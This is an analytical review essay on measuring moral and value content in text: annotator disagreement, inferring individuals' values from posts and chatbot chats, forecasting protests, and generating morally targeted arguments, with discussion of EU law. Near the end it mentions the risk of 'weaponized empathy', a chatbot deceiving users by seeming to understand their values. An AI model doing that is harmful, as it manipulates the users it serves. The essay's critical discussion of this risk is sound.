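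The best argument for perspectivism is that a majority vote discards some groups' answers more often than others'. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers confuse statistical bias with prejudice. An annotator whose answers are far from the average is statistically biased, but may not be prejudiced or careless. An annotator who belongs to the community a text concerns may understand it better than the majority does. Adding more annotators from the same population doesn't help, because the minority will still be outvoted.

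Some evidence suggests that readers differ systematically in the values they see. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement, stimulation and both kinds of security, Epstein and colleagues found that people who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in posts. At the usual significance threshold, we would expect about one such result in 19 tests by chance. Republicans were also more likely to see six of the values, including humility and nature.

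But a systematic difference can also come from a misunderstanding rather than a difference in perspective, because someone who misunderstands the instructions will make the same mistake repeatedly. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) warn that disagreement can mix genuine perspectives with confusion and fatigue. Fatigue is a realistic concern here, since the participants spent about an hour on their ratings.

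### One model, 23 annotators

Ren and colleagues tested whether a classifier can learn the differences between the 23 annotators of the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus. They trained a separate BERT model for each foundation to predict whether a given annotator would choose the virtue, the vice or neither.

Their simpler version gives each annotator three numbers, one to add to BERT's score for each possible answer. Suppose BERT gives a tweet scores of 0.2 for care, −1.0 for harm and 0.6 for neither, so it would normally predict "neither". If an annotator's numbers are +0.5 for care and −0.3 for neither, these scores become 0.7 and 0.3, and the prediction for that annotator changes to "care". The more complex version gives each annotator 771 numbers, which also determine how features of the text affect the prediction.

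| Foundation | Same prediction for everyone | Three numbers per annotator | 771 numbers per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.573 | 0.646 | 0.713 |
| Care | 0.674 | 0.702 | 0.751 |
| Fairness | 0.697 | 0.711 | 0.749 |
| Loyalty | 0.621 | 0.643 | 0.700 |
| Purity | 0.563 | 0.627 | 0.729 |
| Average | 0.626 | 0.668 | 0.728 |

These are macro F1 scores for predicting individual annotators' answers on new tweets. A classifier that predicts the same answer for every annotator must be wrong about at least one of them whenever they disagree. The gains are large, especially for authority and purity, so much of the disagreement in this corpus is predictable.

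The model may not have learned the annotators' moral perspectives. When Ren and colleagues replaced the three learned numbers with how often each annotator used each answer compared with the average, the classifier did about equally well. The simpler version's gain therefore comes mainly from information about which annotators apply a label readily. Annotators might do so because they have strong moral concerns or just because they interpret the instructions loosely. The researchers had no data on the annotators' politics or values to help them tell which.

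Topics may also explain part of the gain. Some groups of annotators never labelled the same tweets, and moral labels are much more common in some topics than in others. Knowing who labelled a tweet can therefore help predict its topic. BERT can often recognise the topic from the text, so this probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Testing the model only on annotators who read the same tweets would remove the problem.

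The more complex version did worse than ordinary BERT at predicting the aggregated labels. To get one answer per tweet, the researchers averaged this version's predictions for all 23 annotators, including those who had never worked on the tweet's topic. A model of individual annotators therefore won't necessarily predict the group's label well, which is a drawback for researchers who need a single label.

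### Separating mistakes from perspectives

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) designed *NUTMEG* to remove annotators' mistakes while keeping systematic disagreement. Older methods, like the one Skórski and Landowska used, assume that each text has one true label, whereas NUTMEG assumes one for each group of annotators. It models each person as either giving their group's label or answering without regard to it, and estimates how often they do the latter. NUTMEG keeps an unusual answer if most members of a minority group give it, but is more likely to treat it as a mistake if only one person does.

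Ivey and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 150 annotators, 20% of them in a minority group. Older methods became worse at recovering the minority's labels as the two groups differed on more of the 500 items, while NUTMEG remained fairly accurate. NUTMEG's estimates of each annotator's reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true figures, compared with 0.58 for an older method.

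These data suit NUTMEG unusually well, because Ivey and colleagues generated them from NUTMEG's assumption that every group has one true label. The minority's labels would also be hard to estimate in practice, because with five annotators per item, about a third of the items have no minority annotator (0.8⁵ = 0.33).

Researchers also have to choose how to group annotators. Xu and Jurgens report that demographics explain annotators' differences in some tasks but not in others. They also cite evidence that people's moral values influence judgments of offensiveness more than geography or culture does. Grouping annotators by their own values may therefore work better than grouping them by age or gender when the task is to label values in text.

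### Predicting where people will disagree

A researcher may only need to know which texts readers will disagree about, for example to collect more labels for them. *Will Annotators Disagree?* compares two ways to identify such texts, using the original annotator answers behind the ValueEval'23 labels. It covers the eight most common value categories and the four annotators who labeled the most arguments in common. An argument counts as subjective for a value if at least one annotator's answer differs from the others'.

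The indirect method predicts each annotator's answer and checks whether the predictions differ. Its average F1 was between 0.25 and 0.36, below the 0.51 of random guessing. The direct method trains a classifier to predict disagreement. It scored 0.70 with BERT and 0.80 with Llama 3.1.

The direct method's advantage is probably much smaller than it appears from these figures. The researchers balanced its data by adding machine-written paraphrases of arguments from the rarer class, which they couldn't do for the indirect method. Random guessing had a precision between 0.51 and 0.55 for all eight values. Its precision equals the share of subjective cases, which suggests that the direct method's test data had been balanced too. The indirect method's precision averaged 0.40 at most, so it was probably tested on data in which disagreement was less common. If so, the F1 scores are not comparable.

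If the paraphrases appear mostly among the subjective arguments, a classifier could also do well by recognising machine-written text. It should then do best on values with little real disagreement, because those needed the most paraphrases. Llama showed this pattern, with a rank correlation of −0.97 between its F1 and the share of subjective arguments. The researchers suggest that disagreement over highly subjective values is subtler and harder to learn. Testing the classifiers only on the original arguments would help to decide between these explanations.

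Even a reliable version would not show why people disagree. The researchers acknowledge that differences between annotators can be noise, and a classifier that predicts disagreement may only be detecting confusing sentences. It would still help in deciding which arguments need more annotators.

### Does a personalised label still describe the text?

Different labels for the same post raise the question of whether the labels are about the post at all. Valette (2024), in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, argues that perspectivism mistakes sincerity for truth. On this view, an annotator's honest reaction is a fact about the annotator, so a dataset of such reactions describes the annotators rather than the texts. Valette adds that if sincerity is what matters, we should also ask whether annotators were tired, hungry or unhappy, since this affects their reactions too.

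Personal labels are still evidence about the text, because the text limits which readings are reasonable. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of a painting of a bird, which people might reasonably label "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". Similarly, no reader of the post on invisible disabilities thought that it expressed tradition. A personalised label describes how a text affects a particular reader, and it would change if the text did.

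For some purposes this is the right thing to measure. If users want a feed with more posts that express caring, it should contain posts that they recognise as caring, even if most people would disagree. But Fleisig and colleagues warn that someone still has to decide when personalisation is appropriate. A system that adapts to its users could also reinforce misinformation that they already believe.

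Valette's objection is stronger when researchers want to compare texts. Suppose they find that one newspaper appeals to security more often than another. If different readers labelled the two newspapers, the difference could come from the readers, as it may have in the Hebrew and French news data. Personalised labels make this problem worse if each text gets a label for a different person.

Researchers can avoid the problem by using the same set of readers for both newspapers. They could predict how each of 1,000 people would label every article, and report that, say, 60% would see security in a typical article from the first newspaper and 40% in a typical article from the second. The difference would come from the articles, and the percentages would still show how far readers disagree. This would require a model that works for people and texts outside its training data, which Epstein and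 colleagues have not yet tested.

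## From texts to people: value profiles, protest forecasts and targeted arguments

Classifiers of moral rhetoric and values label texts, but many of their proposed uses concern the people who write or read them. Researchers have estimated the values of thousands of Reddit users, tried to forecast violence from tweets, and generated arguments for audiences with particular moral concerns. People can make the same argument from different motives, so a profile of a person needs evidence that their writing reveals what they value. The most direct evidence comes from studies that compare people's writing with their answers to a questionnaire.

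### Comparing texts with questionnaires

Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) recruited 767 people online for *Values in Words*. Each person wrote for at least six minutes about the values that guide their life and completed the Schwartz Value Survey, which asks people to rate the importance of 57 values. The researchers grouped words that tended to appear in the same essays into 16 themes, such as religion, honesty and work. They then compared how often each person used each theme's words with that person's survey scores for Schwartz's ten original values.

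Some of the links made sense. For example, people who wrote more about religion tended to score higher on tradition and lower on self-direction. But the links were weak. For most pairs of theme and survey value, R² was below 0.01, meaning that one accounted for less than 1% of the variation between people in the other. This is surprising because the researchers had asked people directly to describe their values.

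The links were even weaker on Facebook, where 1,260 users had taken the survey. Only about 14 of the 160 pairs reached an R² of 0.01.

Boyd and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire is inadequate because the themes from the value essays better predicted what people do. The researchers found 27 themes in participants' essays about their past week. The value themes were linked to 14 of these and the survey scores to only six. But this comparison favours the value essays. The same people wrote both sets of essays, so someone who likes to write about their family will probably do so in each. There were also 16 value themes but only ten survey scores, which gave the themes more chances to match. A fairer test would use behaviour that researchers can observe without relying on a person's own words, such as donations.

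Kennedy, Atari and colleagues (2021) found stronger links in *Moral concerns are differentially observable in language*, which paired 107,798 Facebook posts by 2,691 people with the writers' answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. When they predicted the answers of people left out of training, R² ranged from 0.04 for fairness to 0.21 for purity.

These figures correspond to correlations of about 0.20 and 0.46. If the scores follow a normal distribution, using the predictions to guess whether a person scores above or below the median would give the right answer about 56% of the time for fairness and 65% for purity, compared with 50% by chance. So people's posts contain some information about their moral concerns, but far too little to describe an individual with confidence.

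Much of this information doesn't come from moral rhetoric. According to the study's 2020 preprint, purely moral language predicted people's concerns poorly, and people who cared strongly about purity shared religious and spiritual content. *The Relationship between Moral Concerns and Language* (2020), a conference poster by the same team, reports only a few associations between people's moral concerns and dictionary counts of moral words. People who used more virtue words tended to score higher on care and purity, and people who used more vice words tended to score lower on authority.

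One likely reason is that people seldom post about morality. Another study by Atari and colleagues found moral language in only 2.2% of Facebook posts, according to PsyPost's *Everyday talk contains less moral content than assumed, study finds*. At that rate, an average participant in the questionnaire study, with 40 posts, would have written about one moral post. Nearly half of the moral content concerned fairness, yet fairness was the hardest concern to predict, so a concern can be common in people's language without showing who cares about it most.

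The order of the foundations may also differ between countries and platforms. *Appraisal of the Fairness Moral Foundation Predicts the Language Use* (Matsuo, Du and Sasahara, 2021) compared Japanese Twitter users' questionnaire answers with the moral words in their tweets. In this group, concern for fairness was the foundation that predicted moral language.

### Can a language model do better?

A language model can use details that a word count misses, and people tell chatbots a lot about their lives. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat with an AI companion called Day for about a month. Participants sent an average of 159 messages each, and Day's instructions did not mention values. A language model then used each person's conversations to predict their answers to Schwartz's newer 57-item questionnaire.

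The predicted scores on the 19 values had a rank correlation of about 0.58 with people's own answers. On the questionnaire's six-point scale, 30% of the predictions were exactly right and 64% were within one point.

These results are less impressive than they seem. Most people rate benevolence above power, so a program that predicted the same typical profile for everyone would probably also have a positive correlation with their answers. A program that always answered 5 would be within one point whenever a person chose 4, 5 or 6. To judge how much the language model had learned about each individual, we would need to know how much better it did than these simple rules.

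The model tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition, perhaps partly because of gaps in the conversations. One participant pointed out that if they keep talking about their job, a listener will form an impression of them based on the job, although it is only one part of their life.

In a blind comparison, 15 of the 20 participants thought that a chart of their questionnaire answers represented them better than a chart of the model's predictions. Some who preferred the model's chart realised that they had misread questions or avoided strong answers, so a mismatch doesn't always mean the model was wrong. By the end, 13 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. But this shows only that they found the results convincing. Yun and colleagues warn that a well-written explanation can sway people even if it is inaccurate.

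*EAVIT* (2025) reports that a value detector could infer questionnaire answers from written opinions on 20 social topics. Simulated versions of 20 real people, based on their questionnaire answers, wrote the opinions. The simulation produces text to match a known set of values, whereas real people write for many other reasons, so the test avoids the main difficulty.

Studies of personality have much larger samples and suggest what to expect. Peters and Matz (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to infer five broad personality traits from Facebook posts. The inferences correlated with people's own ratings at 0.29 on average, about the same as those of models trained for the task. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, Marengo and Settanni (2025) applied two newer models to two years of posts by 1,214 Italians. They emphasise that combining several inferences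 improves reliability.

Newer models may be better at analyzing text, but the texts are also changing. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had language models polish texts that people had written. The meaning stayed almost the same, but differences in the complexity of people's writing shrank by 21% to 50%. The researchers conclude that this makes it harder to learn about authors from their language. The Facebook studies used posts from before ChatGPT, so their results may no longer hold for people who let a chatbot edit what they post.

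### Value profiles of 19,000 Reddit users

In *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?*, Van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues (2023) studied whether Reddit users disagree more when their values differ. They began with pairs of comments from five forums, on Brexit, climate change, Black Lives Matter, the US Democrats and the US Republicans. Annotators had already labelled whether the comments in each pair agreed. The researchers then collected up to 1,000 recent posts by each user from across Reddit. After removing entertainment forums and other irrelevant material, they had 11.4 million comments by about 19,000 people.

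A BERT classifier identified which of Schwartz's ten original values each comment related to. A user's profile gives each value's share of all the values found in their comments. If the classifier found values 100 times and 30 were security, the profile gives security 0.30. Van der Meer and colleagues assume that a larger share means the value matters more to the user.

This assumption is doubtful, partly because of how the researchers trained the classifier. One of the two training datasets labels scenarios as positive or negative with respect to a value, but the researchers merged these two labels. A user who ridicules tradition every day could therefore score as high on tradition as one who defends it.

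The classifier had an F1 of 0.79 on test data from the same sources as its training data, compared with 0.26 for always answering yes. The researchers had no labelled Reddit comments to test it on. Classifiers usually do worse on a new kind of text, and the results give some reason to think that this one did. Stimulation, which concerns novelty and excitement, was the most common value in three of the five groups of users and the second most common in the other two, but it was one of the rarest in the ValueEval'23 arguments. It seems more likely that the classifier assigned the label too often than that people who discuss politics on Reddit write about excitement that much.

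The researchers ran 100 tests of whether users who disagreed had less similar profiles. They varied the forum, the measure of similarity and the minimum number of values found in a user's comments. For each test, they calculated a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if the hypothesis is true than if there is no difference. They counted a factor above 3 as evidence for the hypothesis and one below 1/3 as evidence against it.

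Most of the tests favoured no difference. Only six had a Bayes factor above 3, the largest about 17, and five of the six came from the Black Lives Matter forum. Even if values made no difference, up to one test in 17 could produce a factor that large, so finding one among 100 overlapping tests is weak evidence.

Van der Meer and colleagues suggest that the link appeared in this forum because its users had the most diverse values. But their formula gives similar profiles a higher score, and this forum had the highest average score (0.34). Unless they mistakenly reported distances instead of similarities, its users' profiles were the most alike.

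None of these tests shows whether the profiles are accurate, because the researchers never compared a Reddit user's estimated profile with that user's own questionnaire answers. They collected questionnaire answers from 26 paid participants instead, and asked each one whether they agreed with 22 Reddit posts. They then compared the participant's questionnaire profile with the estimated profile of each post's author, and most of the results were inconclusive.

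The researchers acknowledge that they need posts and questionnaires from the same people. Until someone compares the two, it is safer to treat the profiles as descriptions of what users write about. Adding the profiles to a classifier that predicts disagreement improved it only marginally.

### Moral tweets and violent protests

Forecasting a protest doesn't require accurate profiles of individuals, because random errors about them partly cancel out when added together. Mooijman, Hoover and colleagues (2018), in *Moralization in social networks and the emergence of violence during protests*, studied the 2015 protests over the death of Freddie Gray. They trained a neural network on 4,800 labelled tweets to tell moral from nonmoral ones, then applied it to 18 million tweets from cities where the protests took place.

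The period included 12 days without a protest, 11 with peaceful protests and four with violent ones. Violent days had 1.88 times as many moral tweets as days without a protest but only about 8% more tweets in total, so the increase didn't come just from more people tweeting. Peaceful protest days had no clear increase in moral tweets.

This doesn't show that moral tweets come before violence, because people also tweet about violence after it happens. Mooijman and colleagues therefore compared hourly counts of moral tweets with hourly arrests in Baltimore. They used a Granger causality test, which checks whether adding the past values of one series improves predictions of another made from its own past values. Despite the test's name, a positive result doesn't establish that one causes the other.

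Moral tweets predicted later arrests (p = 0.0002), and arrests predicted later moral tweets (p = 0.04). In a separate model, an increase of one standard deviation in moral tweets over four hours (on a logarithmic scale) was associated with 27% more arrests in the following hour.

A delay in arrests could produce this result even if the tweets gave no advance warning of violence. Suppose a crowd starts breaking windows at three o'clock, people tweet angrily about it at half past three, and the police make arrests at five. The tweets would then predict the arrests, even though people posted them after the violence began. The researchers recognise that the gap between violence and arrests varies, but they had no hourly record of the violence.

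They also ran three experiments on attitudes to violence. Participants read about the 2017 far-right rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, and rated how much they saw protesting against the far right as a moral issue. In the first experiment, with 275 people, those who saw it as more of a moral issue found violence against far-right protesters more acceptable. In the other two, with 201 and 289 people, the researchers told some participants that most Americans shared their moral values and others that few did. Seeing the protest as a moral issue predicted acceptance of violence only among those who believed most people agreed with them.

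The second of these results was only just significant (p = 0.049), but the third experiment replicated it with much stronger evidence. The experiments therefore provide reasonable support for a link between moral conviction, perceived agreement and tolerance of violence. But they measured what people found acceptable, not what they did, and they provide no evidence about tweets.

Mooijman and colleagues call the Twitter results suggestive rather than conclusive, but they still conclude that policy makers could use social networks to track and predict violence at protests. That conclusion goes well beyond their evidence, which includes only four violent days from a single wave of protests. Moral language rises for many other reasons, such as elections and court rulings. A proper test would apply the unchanged model to later protests and count the violent days it missed and the peaceful days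 it flagged as violent.

### Arguments framed for an audience

A system that generates arguments for a group doesn't need to identify any individual's values either, as long as it knows roughly what the group cares about. In *The Moral Debater* (2022), Alshomary, El Baff and colleagues built such a system on top of Project Debater, an IBM program that writes arguments from a collection of 400 million news articles. The user chooses a topic, a side and some moral foundations. The system retrieves sentences about the topic and keeps those that express only the chosen foundations. Project Debater then extracts claims and evidence from these sentences, keeps those on the chosen side and combines them into an argument.

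A BERT classifier identifies the foundations. The researchers had no large set of labelled arguments, so they created training labels automatically. They used 230,000 short argumentative texts, each with a list of the aspects it discusses, and a lexicon that links aspects to foundations ("obedience" to authority, for example). When two of the researchers checked 100 of these labels, both accepted only 44 and at least one accepted 77. The classifier had a macro F1 of 0.40 on the debate arguments that Kobbe and colleagues had labelled, compared with 0.28 for BERT trained on tweets.

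To test the arguments, Alshomary and colleagues hired three committed liberals and three committed conservatives. The participants read three arguments for each side of ten topics and ranked them by how effective they found them. In each set, one argument focused on care and fairness, one focused on loyalty, authority and purity, and the system wrote the third without any moral filter. The table shows the average ranks, from 1 (best) to 3 (worst).

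| Participants | Care and fairness | Loyalty, authority and purity | No moral filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 1.80 | 2.17 | 2.03 |
| Conservatives | 1.63 | 2.23 | 2.13 |

Conservatives ranked the arguments about loyalty, authority and purity slightly lower than liberals did, and they preferred care and fairness even more strongly than liberals did. If people prefer arguments that match their own morals, conservatives should have ranked the loyalty, authority and purity arguments higher. Alshomary and colleagues point out that when an argument opposed their views, conservatives ranked the loyalty, authority and purity version above the unfiltered one, but the difference was only 0.03 ranks (2.19 against 2.22). The published averages for conservatives on these opposing arguments are also identical to those for all six participants, which can't be right because the liberals' averages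 were different.

The study wasn't a good test of moral matching in any case, because the filter for loyalty, authority and purity didn't work. Two of the researchers marked the moral content of every argument. These three foundations made up 66% of the moral content in the arguments meant to focus on them, and 68% in the unfiltered ones, so the conservatives never saw arguments that emphasised them more than usual. The care and fairness filter did work, raising the share of those two foundations from 32% to 53%.

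The participants also only ranked the arguments, so we don't know whether any argument changed their minds. With three people in each group, one person's taste could greatly affect the averages. The researchers acknowledge that their results are preliminary.

Alshomary and colleagues cite better evidence for matching from the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, who found in 2015 that political arguments work better when they fit the audience's morals. Recent evidence on personalised messages in general suggests that the benefit may be small. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, and found that the models' training and prompting affected persuasion much more than personalisation did. They didn't specifically match arguments to people's moral foundations, so matching could still work better than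 other kinds of personalisation.

Talking to a language model may also change a person's values. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) measured the Schwartz values of 200 people in an experiment with three language models, and found that their priorities shifted temporarily towards values with a personal focus after the conversations. This matters for persuasion and for validation, because a questionnaire that someone completes just after talking to a chatbot may not reflect their usual priorities.

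### Why small groups are hard to find

Some of the worst misuses involve searching for a small group, such as dissidents or members of a religious minority. Even an accurate detector would mostly flag people outside the group. Suppose 200 of a platform's 10,000 users belong to the group. A detector with 90% sensitivity would flag 180 of them. If it also had 90% specificity, it would wrongly flag 10% of the other 9,800 users, or 980 people.

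share of flagged users who are not in the group = 980 ÷ (180 + 980) = 84%

For even half of the flagged users to belong to the group, the specificity would have to be about 98%.

The published results fall far short of this imaginary detector. The Facebook study's best result was a correlation of about 0.46, for purity. Assuming that scores follow a normal distribution, if we selected the 2% of people with the highest predicted concern for purity, about 86% of them would not be in the true top 2%, and we would miss about 86% of the people who are.

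These mistakes would affect some groups more than others. People who cared about purity tended to share religious content, so a search for such people would mainly flag those who post about religion. A government that aims to intimidate people may not mind these mistakes, and a more accurate detector would make persecution easier.

Employers could also use value profiles to reject applicants, and forums could use them to exclude members. Van der Meer and colleagues suggest that moderators could choose conversation partners by their profiles, so that a discussion includes enough disagreement. Moderators could just as easily use the same profiles to keep dissenters out. The researchers say that users should be able to influence their own profiles, and that a person should check any classifier's output before it affects anyone.

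Manipulation is a further risk. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot deceives or misdirects users by seeming to understand their values. Of their 20 participants, 17 worried about companies creating value profiles. Alshomary and colleagues say that a persuasive system should tell people how it uses information about them. They want their own system to present a wider range of arguments to both sides of a dispute and help them find shared values, but nothing in its design prevents a campaign from using it only to win.

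Public consultation is a more promising use, because officials usually need to know how common a concern is, not who holds it. The imaginary detector flags 1,160 of 10,000 users, or 11.6%, when the true share is 2%. If we know its error rates, we can correct the total:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false alarm rate) = (0.116 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.02

Such a correction cannot identify which of the flagged users belong to the group. It also requires accurate error rates, especially for rare concerns. If the false alarm rate were 11% instead of 10%, the estimate would fall from 2% to less than 1%. To measure these rates, officials would need to label a sample of the comments they had received. They could also ask participants whether a program had correctly identified the values in their comments, as Liscio and colleagues proposed for the Dutch energy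 survey.

### EU law on inferred beliefs

The EU restricts this kind of profiling through its General Data Protection Regulation. Article 9 prohibits processing personal data that reveal political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a Lithuanian case that this includes data that reveal such information only through inference. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that the prohibition applies whether or not the company was trying to obtain the information and whether or not the information is correct, so a company can't defend a profile of someone's political opinions by pointing out that its classifier is often wrong.

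The regulation doesn't mention Schwartz values or moral foundations. A score for hedonism may well fall outside Article 9, but a purity score that largely reflects religious posts could reveal a religious belief. Article 9 also has exceptions for scientific research with legal safeguards and for information that people have clearly made public themselves. The second exception may cover a political opinion that someone states openly on Reddit, but it is much harder to apply to an opinion that a classifier infers from their comments about something else.

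The rules for political advertising are stricter. Since October 2025, Regulation 2024/900 has required anyone who uses personal data to target political adverts online to have collected the data from the person concerned, with explicit consent for that purpose. It also bans targeting based on profiles that use the sensitive data in Article 9, even with consent. A party therefore can't infer from people's posts which voters are religious conservatives and send them adverts about purity. But these rules concern who sees an advert, so the party can still write one that appeals to purity and show it to everyone.
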